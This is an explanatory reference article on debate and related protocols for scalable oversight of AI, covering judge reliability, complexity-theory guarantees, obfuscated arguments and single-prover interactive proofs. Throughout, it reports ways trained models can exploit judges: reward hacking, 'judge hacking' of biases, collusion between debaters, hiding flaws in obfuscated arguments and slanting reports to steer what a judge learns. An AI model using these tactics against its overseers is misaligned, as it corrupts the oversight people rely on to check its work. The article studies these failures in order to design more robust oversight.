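# Does AI debate need two opposing sides when the judge is reliable?

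## What is debate as an oversight method, and what can "a reliable judge" mean?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check directly. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods by which a weaker supervisor can correctly judge or train a more capable AI system. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea these methods share as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

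Developers need such methods because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those scores, and the developer then adjusts the first model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Irving and colleagues were worried about harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, and an explanation of the flaw may also be hard to assess. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound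 truthful whether or not they are.

Simple arithmetic turns a judge's verdicts into rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another wrote a critique of it. The researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times, then gave the solver a reward equal to the fraction *r* of votes in its favour and the critic the remainder, 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The training algorithm then made higher-reward kinds of output more likely, while the judge stayed fixed. The researchers used the ground truth, meaning the known correct answer, only to measure the results, so the model also learns from any mistakes the judge makes. Reward hacking means raising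 the reward by exploiting those mistakes instead of doing the task better.

### One debate, move by move

In the simplest version of debate, two models, conventionally named Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Alice and Bob are normally copies of one model, which trains against itself (self-play). After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running the debate.

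OpenAI's 2018 post *AI safety via debate* gives the example of a debate about the best place to go on holiday. Alice, who has supposedly done some research for the user, answers Alaska. The judge can't easily tell whether a better place exists. Bob answers Bali, which may sound convincing because it is warmer. Alice replies that the user can't go to Bali because the passport won't arrive in time, a problem the judge had not considered. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one player no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind.

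A judge who ruled right after the two opening answers would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport. One move later, the same judge would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The players follow a single line of argument down to a claim small enough for the judge to assess, without listing every relevant consideration, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A player who abandons the line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, Irving and colleagues would give the win to Bob, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. This assumes the players are strong enough to find the objections that matter, and it rests on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

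In the original proposal, both players may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The hope was that well-trained players would compete to tell the truth most convincingly. Experimenters have mostly used a stricter format, in which a question has one right and one wrong answer and each debater is assigned one of them. This guarantees a disagreement and makes it easy to score the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added an intermediate form called open debate, where one debater defends the answer the model would have given itself and the other has to oppose it.

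### Other ways to use the same judge

The simplest alternative is direct answering, where the judge chooses between Alaska and Bali without help. This is a baseline, not an oversight method, because the stronger model plays no part in it.

In assigned consultancy, the judge hears one model, the consultant, argue for an answer picked by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time. A coin toss would decide whether the consultant recommends Alaska or Bali, and the judge could then ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced the format as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which a single expert of doubtful honesty faces someone who cannot check its claims. To make the comparison with debate fair, they let the consultant write twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge read the same amount of argument in both formats. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) still used consultancy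 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with the same number of rounds as their debates.

In open consultancy, the model chooses which side to argue instead of being assigned one by a coin toss. In the version defined in *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), training rewards the model for picking a side and justifying it as convincingly as it can, and the side it picks on a new question is the final answer. Roger remarks that ordinary RLHF is already close to this, because a reward model that gives a high score to an answer with a justification is more or less rewarding the justification for being convincing. Everyday use is similar too, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. The difference between assigned and open consultancy matters a good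 deal when consultancy is the baseline for debate, because only the assigned consultant has to argue for answers it would not choose.

The last arrangement has a proposer and a critic. The proposer recommends Alaska, the critic assesses that answer without recommending another destination, and the judge accepts or rejects Alaska. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let their critic agree or disagree with the proposer, which makes it more like a second checker than an advocate. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected the solution, so it had an incentive to get even correct solutions rejected.

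### What "two sides" bundles together

Debate differs from consultancy in more than one way, and someone who says oversight needs "two opposing sides" could have any of these differences in mind.

One thing debate adds is a second model, which may notice something that the first one missed or left out. This could help even if the two models did not disagree.

Opposed rewards are a separate matter, which Irving and colleagues justify by the risk of collusion. The designers have no independent definition of honesty, so they can't simply reward both players for behaving honestly, and two players with a shared interest could agree on false statements that sound consistent. Rewarding Bob when Alice loses gives him a reason to expose her. Experiments that prompt models without training them strictly speaking use no rewards, and the opposition consists of instructions to win.

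Another feature of debate is repeated turns of reply, which let Bob answer the passport objection. A consultancy can also have many turns, with the judge asking the questions, and a debate can have almost none. Elasky and colleagues tested an openings-only debate, in which the judge rules after seeing the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement.

Designers can also have two models take turns without making them opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with two models that have given different answers. Both models are given the task of finding the truth, so they look for the premise or inference behind their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer after each exchange. If they converge, the judge only has to verify what they agree on. The design assumes that the models broadly follow their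 instructions, and Jiang and colleagues concede that it is about as vulnerable to a dishonest model as debate is.

| Protocol | What the judge hears about the holiday | Second voice | Opposed rewards | Turns of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Assigned consultancy | A case for a destination picked by coin toss | No | No | Usually, with the judge |
| Open consultancy | A case for the destination the model chose | No | No | Optional |
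| Proposer and critic | A case for one destination, and comments on it | Yes | In some versions | Optional |
| Disagreement resolution | Two models trying to agree | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debate | Cases for two rival destinations | Yes | Yes | Usually |

### Four senses of "reliable"

A judge can also be reliable in different ways. The four categories below and their names are specific to this reference.

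An accurate judge usually reaches the right verdict on the whole question unaided, which can be measured by direct answering. In experimental papers, "judge accuracy" often means how frequently the judge is right after reading the arguments, which depends on the protocol as much as on the judge. Carro and colleagues report both figures for non-expert human judges on ten scientific and technological topics. By design, about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief. They picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Only the first figure measures accuracy in the sense used here, and it is too low for them to count as accurate judges.

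A sound checker makes no mistakes on the small steps it examines, though it cannot examine them all. A beginner watching two experts play the board game Go is a sound checker but not an accurate judge. The beginner can check that every move is legal and count the score at the end, but doesn't know which opening move is best. Theoretical work on debate mostly uses this sense of reliability. This work models reasoning as a very large tree with human judgments at the tips of the branches, and a debate visits only a few of them. Whether people are sound checkers is less clear than the Go example suggests. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. They leave open the empirical question of whether people are good at checking such inferences.

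A truth-favouring judge finds the best case for the true answer more convincing than the best case for a false one. Roger writes this as c_c > c_i, where c_c and c_i are how convincing the expert can be when arguing for the correct and incorrect sides of a given question. A judge can meet this condition and still often be wrong. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described an AI judge in an earlier experiment that believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. Suppose that such a judge believed 95% of correct consultants and 85% of incorrect ones. Under assigned consultancy it would be right in (95 + 15) / 2 = 55% of cases, barely better than chance. If those rates held on each question, it would still favour the truth, and a model that could predict them and was optimising to be believed would do best by choosing the correct side. A commenter on Roger's post objected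 that convincingness is not a fixed property of an argument. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or a proof that it is irrational, after reading only that one, yet choose correctly when shown both. If so, a judge may favour the truth in a debate but not in a consultancy.

An exploitation-resistant judge stays accurate while models are trained to win its approval, which is harder than having a low error rate on ordinary questions. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those to which trained debaters would steer them. A judge might be wrong on very few ordinary questions, but debaters might learn to concentrate on those few. Carro and colleagues call the exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking". A 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues illustrates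 the difference between accuracy and resistance to exploitation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the model it supervised could at the start. When that model trained against the judge with no critic present, the reward went up while the judge's verdicts corresponded less and less to the truth. This weakness can also be probed without training. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberately introduced rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges, in debates whose correct answer the experimenters know.

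In the trivial case, the judge is accurate on the whole question unaided, so it needs neither a debate nor an adviser. It can simply answer, and a developer can reward the model for giving the same answer. The judge's time may be expensive, which is a reason to train a cheaper model to predict its verdicts, as Irving and colleagues already suggest, but not a reason to add an opponent. In a related result, Jiang and colleagues prove that a judge must be less capable than the better of its two advisers if consulting them never lowers its expected accuracy, however they conduct their discussion, and at least one way of conducting it raises that accuracy.

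Real judges are accurate only to a degree, and even a fairly accurate judge can fall short of the trivial case. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without planting any prior belief in them, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% before the debates to 90.40% after them (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be chance (p = .068). Unaided accuracy of about 85% therefore left room for improvement but did not predict whether debate would help.

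## If the judge never errs on what it checks, what does a second debater add?

Suppose a company has to decide whether to sign a contract with 1,000 clauses. Its judge can always tell whether a clause it reads would harm the company, but doesn't have time to read them all. The judge can still be wrong about the contract as a whole, because a single unread clause could change the verdict.

If the contract contains a harmful clause, one adviser, Alice, can easily prove it by pointing to the clause for the judge to read. She has no similar way to prove that the contract contains none, because the judge may agree that every clause she shows is harmless when she has left out a harmful one. Spot checks don't help much. If one of 1,000 clauses is harmful, a judge who reads ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

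Now suppose a second adviser, Bob, earns a reward whenever the judge rejects Alice's claim. If the contract has a harmful clause, Bob names it, and the judge reads only that clause. If Bob names a harmless clause, or none, Alice's claim stands. Bob's failure to name a harmful clause is the judge's evidence that none exists, because he had the incentive and the ability to find one. The judge can settle Bob's objection without error, but needs Bob to say which clause to read.

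Alice can prove that a harmful clause exists without Bob, so he is needed only when the answer is that there is none. But nobody knows in advance which answer is true. Harm can also come from two clauses in combination. A contract with 1,000 clauses has 499,500 pairs, but Bob still has to name only one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses legal drafting as its motivating example. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying experts to read every contract a model writes during training would be far too expensive.

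### For some x, for every y

In a real contract, one clause can cancel another. Alice might therefore claim that the contract has a harmful clause which no other clause cancels. In logical notation this is ∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1, or "for some x, for every y, H equals 1". Here x is the clause Alice calls harmful and y is the clause Bob offers as the remedy. H is the judge's verdict after reading those two clauses: 1 if the harm stands and 0 if Bob's clause removes it. With three candidates on each side, the verdicts might look like this:

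| Alice's clause (x) | Bob answers with 90, a cap on penalties | Bob answers with 301, a right to end renewals | Bob answers with 718, a choice of court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, late-delivery penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 212, automatic renewal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 655, unlimited liability | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The claim is true because the bottom row contains only 1s, so Alice wins by choosing clause 655. If she chose clause 40 instead, Bob would win by answering with clause 90. If a lawyer redrafted clause 90 to cap liability as well, the bottom row would also contain a 0. Bob could then answer any choice Alice made, and the claim would be false. The table for the full contract has 999,000 cells, and the judge reads one. Without Bob, Alice could still name clause 655, but the judge would have to compare it with the other 999 clauses.

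Irving and colleagues generalised this in 2018. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the question's length n (n² or n³, say) instead of doubling with each added symbol. By assumption, H is right about the small matters put to it, which makes it a sound checker.

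Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one prover gives it a written proof, it can also answer those in NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Alice gives a proof of this kind when she points to a harmful clause. Each further reply adds another "for every" or "for some" to the formula and another level of difficulty. If the number of replies can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. H stays the same throughout, so the step from NP to PSPACE comes entirely from letting the two sides answer each other.

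Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. The comparison also assumes that a single prover submits a written proof. On purely mathematical problems, a single prover who has to answer the judge's random questions can reach PSPACE too. Irving and colleagues describe the whole correspondence as an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE.

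### Twenty rounds for a million steps

A short exchange can settle a dispute over a very long computation by repeatedly halving the disputed part.

Say Alice claims that a computation of one million steps ends in a certain state, and Bob disagrees. The judge can carry out any single step but not a million. Alice first states the result after 500,000 steps. If Bob thinks this midpoint is wrong, he disputes the first half; otherwise he disputes the second. Alice then states the midpoint of the half he chose, and so on. The disputed stretch always begins at a state they both accept and ends at one they disagree about. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, which the judge carries out. If Alice was right from the beginning, Bob ends up disputing a correct step and loses.

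Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. When asked how many are below 50, she correctly says 15, so she must claim that there are 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob disputes the upper half, and the halving continues until Alice has to defend a single number as prime, perhaps 91, which the judge finds is divisible by 7.

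A judge that never errs on what it checks can decide a debate after reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of a debate that the judge has to inspect. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the address of one he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the result Alice claimed there and the two inputs to that operation. For a computation of about a million operations, that is 20 bits for the address and 3 for the values, or 23 in total. They also prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. But these results assume all-powerful debaters, and the judge can read so little only because Bob never fails to find the faulty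 operation.

### Human judgment as an oracle

In the 2018 result, the honest debater may need exponentially many steps to work out what to say, which no trained model could manage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the judge asks for human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the computation is.

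Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. They point out that the famous results about single provers fail when a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle, because those results depend on a precise mathematical definition of what counts as correct. Nobody can write such a definition for a rater's opinion about a contract, for example. Competition between provers still works, because Bob only has to point to the place where the judge should consult the oracle. Competition may not be the only solution, though. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle.

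In the simplest doubly-efficient protocol, Alice writes out her entire reasoning, Bob points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks that location. The participants can also cross-examine a debater by questioning a copy that has not seen the earlier messages, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. If the debate were about a contract, a human rater would see the same small number of sentences whether the contract had 100 clauses or 10,000. During training, the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say, so only the judge's checks take human time. After training, the system still runs the debate, but without a human, and accepts Alice's output unless Bob points to a flaw.

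People also disagree with one another, so a second version lets the oracle answer randomly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a model reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study because of a clear methodological flaw, and must state the probability that a person would see that flaw, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them agree with her about the flaw. The number of raters needed grows with the square of K, which measures how much small shifts in human opinion can change the final conclusion, so the method needs few raters only when the conclusion is not too sensitive to those shifts.

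These guarantees hold only if Alice can write out an argument that people could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. They also treat the oracle's answers as the truth, so they don't protect against a judge with systematic blind spots. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle gives wrong answers to some subset of questions.

### Flaws that neither side can find

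Bob could read all 1,000 clauses of the contract. In a larger argument, he may be certain that there is an error but have no practical way to find it. Beth Barnes described this problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020 with an example about prime numbers.

A very large number N is the product of two secret primes, and a fast test shows that it is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. She splits the candidate factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor N to say which one. Nobody has an efficient method for this, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty for its security. So Bob guesses a range, Alice splits it into ten again, and after enough rounds he almost certainly ends up at a number that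 isn't a factor. The judge correctly checks that this number does not divide N and awards the debate to Alice.

The judge made no mistake here, and Bob was honest and wanted to win. The inference from the contract example failed because an opponent's failure to find a flaw is evidence that there is none only if he could have found one. The example also counts against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Alice's lie takes her almost no effort. Arguments like Alice's arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out the complete argument, but this loses the main advantage of the halving procedure, which is that the debaters develop only the part under dispute.

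Their own solution changes Bob's job. In prover-estimator debate, he no longer has to say which claim is false.

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her answer down into smaller claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to those claims.
3. Alice chooses one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round.
4. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error. In the middle rounds, the protocol compares Bob's new estimates with his previous one. In the last round, it compares his estimate with human judgment.

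Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one claim, probably a true one, on which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to at most 0.01, and she earns almost nothing. Bob therefore benefits when nobody can locate the flaw, whereas in ordinary recursive debate Alice would. An honest Alice who knows the answers can still pick out a bad estimate. The possible rewards grow each round, so when she finally catches Bob in an error, she gains more than she has lost in earlier rounds.

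Bob can now attack a true conclusion by being slightly pessimistic about many of its supporting claims. To prevent this, the protocol needs honest arguments to be stable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define with a number ρ. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and the claim counts as true if a majority do. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the supporting papers to be wrong, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 parts to be correct has ρ = 1,000, because any single error makes it fail.

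"No clause in this contract is harmful" is an argument of the second kind, as sensitive as an argument with 1,000 parts can be. That sensitivity doesn't matter for a contract that Bob can read in full, but it matters a good deal for long mathematical proofs, where every line counts and there may be an enormous number of places to search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that software can verify for these, and keeping debate for fuzzier questions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

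Their main theorem shows that an honest Alice who knows the answer to every claim in a stable argument wins against any Bob. It also shows that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who wins on average and needs computing power comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. When the only arguments available for a true conclusion are unstable, the protocol rejects them, which makes it less useful but not less safe. A July 2026 correction fixed an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

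The guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. It is also based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. This means there is a good Bob for any given Alice, but each Alice may need a different Bob. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims Alice makes per round, so she can make only a few at a time.

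### Bob as an auditor

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) removes some of these weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks her answer into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately, or choose one of the claims at random for the next round, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. At the end, a human judges a single claim.

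If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her and she is lying about having a majority, at least a quarter of the papers she listed must be false examples. Bob can pick a listed paper at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false one, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one false example would reverse the result, so Bob objects to the argument itself.

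In general, a debate with d levels catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so surviving one debate is weak evidence that an answer is true. But an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. After 300 repetitions, a lie would have less than a 1% chance of going uncaught. Checking everything instead could mean looking at 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the lowest level.

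Here honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does, and the guarantee applies to each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can access human judgment only by asking questions needs about ρᵈ of them, so no such protocol can do substantially better. This holds even when the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob, with the two treated as one checker in the proof.

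The result also changes what the second debater has to do. In the 2018 theory, Bob has to know which of Alice's claims is false, but Li and colleagues note that in this protocol he only has to understand how her argument is structured. A trusted program with a source of random numbers could probably do much of what Bob does. So for stable arguments, the judge seems to need something independent to choose what to check more than it needs an advocate for the opposite answer. An opponent who can find the flaw is still much faster, as in the contract example, where Bob goes straight to the right clause.

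### A correct verdict can still leave the judge misinformed

All of these theorems concern the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, look at what else the judge learns from a debate. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the debater arguing for this wins. But that debater can choose among many true arguments, and may pick the ones that suggest neglected maintenance, a question nobody asked the judge to decide. The opponent's reward depends only on the verdict about safety, so the opponent gains nothing by correcting a misleading impression about maintenance unless doing so also helps it win.

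Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol in which human judgments are random. Alice reports a probability at each step, and the judge has to tolerate small errors because the estimates are noisy. She can therefore push every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact she wants to convey, with almost no effect on her chance of winning. Until the fact is fully disclosed, the information the transcript carries about it grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the bias. With a bias one tenth as large, Alice would need about 100 times as many steps to convey the same amount.

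This shows that the debater can influence what the judge learns, but not that the judge comes to believe something false, since the hidden fact may well be true. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object to a consistent drift across many recent steps. Looking at 100 steps together lets him detect a bias about ten times smaller than he could detect in one. Under this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, while one whose bias is large enough to detect wins at most 1/150 of the time, though the judge has to do more checking.

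### Debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge

The theory so far also assumes that the debaters know how to play well. In training, they must learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the models know what kinds of judge are possible but not which one they face. The models see only who won, not the correct answers.

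Rewarding each side for winning can go wrong even if the judge applies its own rule perfectly. In one example, the same question comes up in every round, and Alice can use either of two arguments. After the decisive argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies, but after the weak one, it accepts whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while they win and drops them when they lose. She has a 1/4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. She then loses and tries something else if Bob contradicts her, but if he supports her, she wins and keeps giving the wrong answer in every later round.

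The usual mathematical objective, minimising one's losses in the worst case, allows Bob to support Alice even though he seems to have no reason to. In his worst case, Alice makes the right argument every time and he loses every round whatever he does, so all of his strategies are equally good by this measure. The expected number of wrong answers can then be at least a quarter of all rounds. Lechner and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, which counts only the losses that a player could have avoided. This gives Bob a reason to contradict Alice whenever it would help, and the expected number of wrong answers is then at most 1.5, however long the training lasts. More generally, the number of wrong answers never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

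That bound is only useful if the regrets are small. In another example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate in learning the judge's standards are wrong at most once. This seems partly due to the focus on the worst case. On some questions, Alice knows the right answer but has to guess which argument the judge will accept, so she may lose half the time. Her worst-case regret is no higher if she also keeps guessing on an easy question. The examples are artificial, and a real training algorithm might do better, but they show that a sound checker and an opponent don't guarantee that the models learn to answer correctly.

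Occasional errors by the judge make this much worse. Let d be the number of mistakes that cooperating debaters cannot avoid with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues show that for some classes of judge, k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. They also give a method that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that matters less as k grows. On a task that is hard to learn, a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds could therefore leave the models wrong in far more than 1% of them.

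## When can one model prove its answer without an opponent?

A single prover can prove the same class of claims as two debaters, PSPACE, if the judge can ask it random questions. Complexity theorists call this exchange an interactive proof. It requires that an honest prover can convince the judge of a true claim (completeness), and that no prover can convince the judge of a false one, except with some small probability (soundness).

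### Questions the prover cannot predict

Suppose the question is how many settings of two switches, x and y, leave at least one on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, "x or y" has the same value as the polynomial x + y − xy. The right answer is 3, but the prover claims 4.

1. The judge asks for a formula that gives the count for each value of x. The correct formula is x + 1, which gives one setting when x is off and two when x is on. Having claimed a total of 4, the prover must send a formula whose two values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1.
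2. The judge picks a random number between 1 and a million, say 7, and puts it in for x. The prover's formula gives 15.
3. The judge works out the two cases itself. With x = 7, the polynomial equals 7 when y = 0 and 1 when y = 1, which makes 8. The prover has lied.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie could have gone undetected for at most one of the million numbers. The prover also had to send its formula before knowing which number the judge would pick.

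With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, too many to count. But the judge can replace one switch per round with a random number, and after 100 rounds it only has to evaluate the polynomial once. A prover that lies about the total has to keep lying in each new formula until the judge computes the last value itself. For complicated conditions the formulas are curves, which can cross a few more times, so the judge picks from a larger range of numbers. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE extends this method from counting to every question in PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that have an interactive proof with one prover. If one prover and a source of random numbers are enough, the second debater seems unnecessary.

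### Why this fails for human judgment

The judge in the example could evaluate "x or y" at x = 7, although no switch has a setting 7, because it had the condition in mathematical form. It could not do this if one step of the computation were a rater's opinion of clause 40 in the contract. The rater can read clause 40 or clause 41, but the judge would need to ask about a random number that corresponds to no clause, and nobody has a polynomial that describes the rater's opinions.

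A theorem relativises if it stays true when all participants can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle contains. Debate's PSPACE result relativises but IP = PSPACE does not, so a second prover still has a purpose. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi quote the claim by UK AISI's alignment team that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

According to a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which Chen, Kalai and Xi cite, a cleverer protocol with one prover can't get around the problem in general. The result rules out relativising interactive proofs that cover every computation and still save the judge work. Suppose a computation consults the oracle 1,000 times, gets answers with no pattern, and comes out differently if any one of them changes. A lying prover needs to falsify only one answer, and a judge who checks a small sample will probably miss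 it. A contract that a single harmful clause can ruin poses the same difficulty.

### Spot-checking a robust verdict

Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore look for special cases in which one prover is enough. The main case is robust computation. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To produce a wrong output, the prover has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so random checks will probably find a false one.

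Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and is unacceptable only if at least 5% of them are bad, and Alice claims that none are. If 50 or more are bad, the chance that 60 random checks miss all of them is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The same 60 checks would be enough for a contract with a million clauses. But if a single bad clause among the 1,000 would be fatal, 60 checks have only a 6% chance of finding it, and the judge would have to read 950 clauses to have a 95% chance.

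Robustness is also harder to achieve than this example suggests. With a sharp cut-off at 5%, Alice could admit to 49 of a contract's 50 bad clauses and lie about only one. The rule is robust only for contracts far from the cut-off, but Chen, Kalai and Xi's definition requires robustness for every input.

They argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every human answer would not mean much. They also suggest creating robustness through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but it doesn't seem to help with a fatal clause. If 21 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, a prover can hide the fatal one by falsifying 11 of the 21,000 answers, or about 0.05%, which is an even smaller share than one in 1,000. They leave open whether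 redundancy can make natural tasks robust in the sense the proofs need.

For a rule as simple as "no more than 5% bad", the judge can sample clauses without any help from Alice. She becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers. It might look for a second clause that cancels each harmful one, for instance, and then weigh up the harms that remain. A sample of clauses wouldn't tell the judge how that calculation ends. The simplest protocol for such cases has five steps:

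1. Alice carries out the whole computation and lists every question it puts to human judgment, together with the answer.
2. She calculates a short code from the list, using a technique known as a hash tree, and sends it to the judge. She can later reveal any entry and prove that it belongs to the list, but she has no practical way to swap in a different entry that fits the code.
3. She proves that she knows a list which matches the code and leads to the verdict she claims. A cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 lets her do this without the judge reading the list.
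4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts those questions to human raters.
5. The judge accepts if the raters' answers match Alice's and all her proofs hold up.

With ε = 5%, the judge asks 40 questions. If Alice has falsified more than 5% of the answers, the chance that all 40 questions miss the false ones is below 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and repeating the protocol reduces it further. Alice must send the code before she learns the judge's selection, because otherwise she could falsify only answers the judge won't check.

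Chen, Kalai and Xi give four protocols in all. In the table below, the permitted error is 2^(−σ), so σ = 10 means about one in a thousand, and d is the number of levels at which later questions depend on earlier answers. The entries omit constant factors, and the second entry also omits logarithmic factors.

| Computation | Lying provers the guarantee covers | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
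| Robust, with no question depending on an earlier answer | All | σ/ε |
| Robust, with d levels of dependent questions | All | σ × d/ε |
| Robust, using cryptography (the five steps above) | Those limited to polynomial time | 1/ε |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 |

In the first two protocols, the judge asks few questions, but its computing time still grows with the size of the computation. Cryptography removes most of that time, but the guarantee then depends on the prover being unable to break the cryptography.

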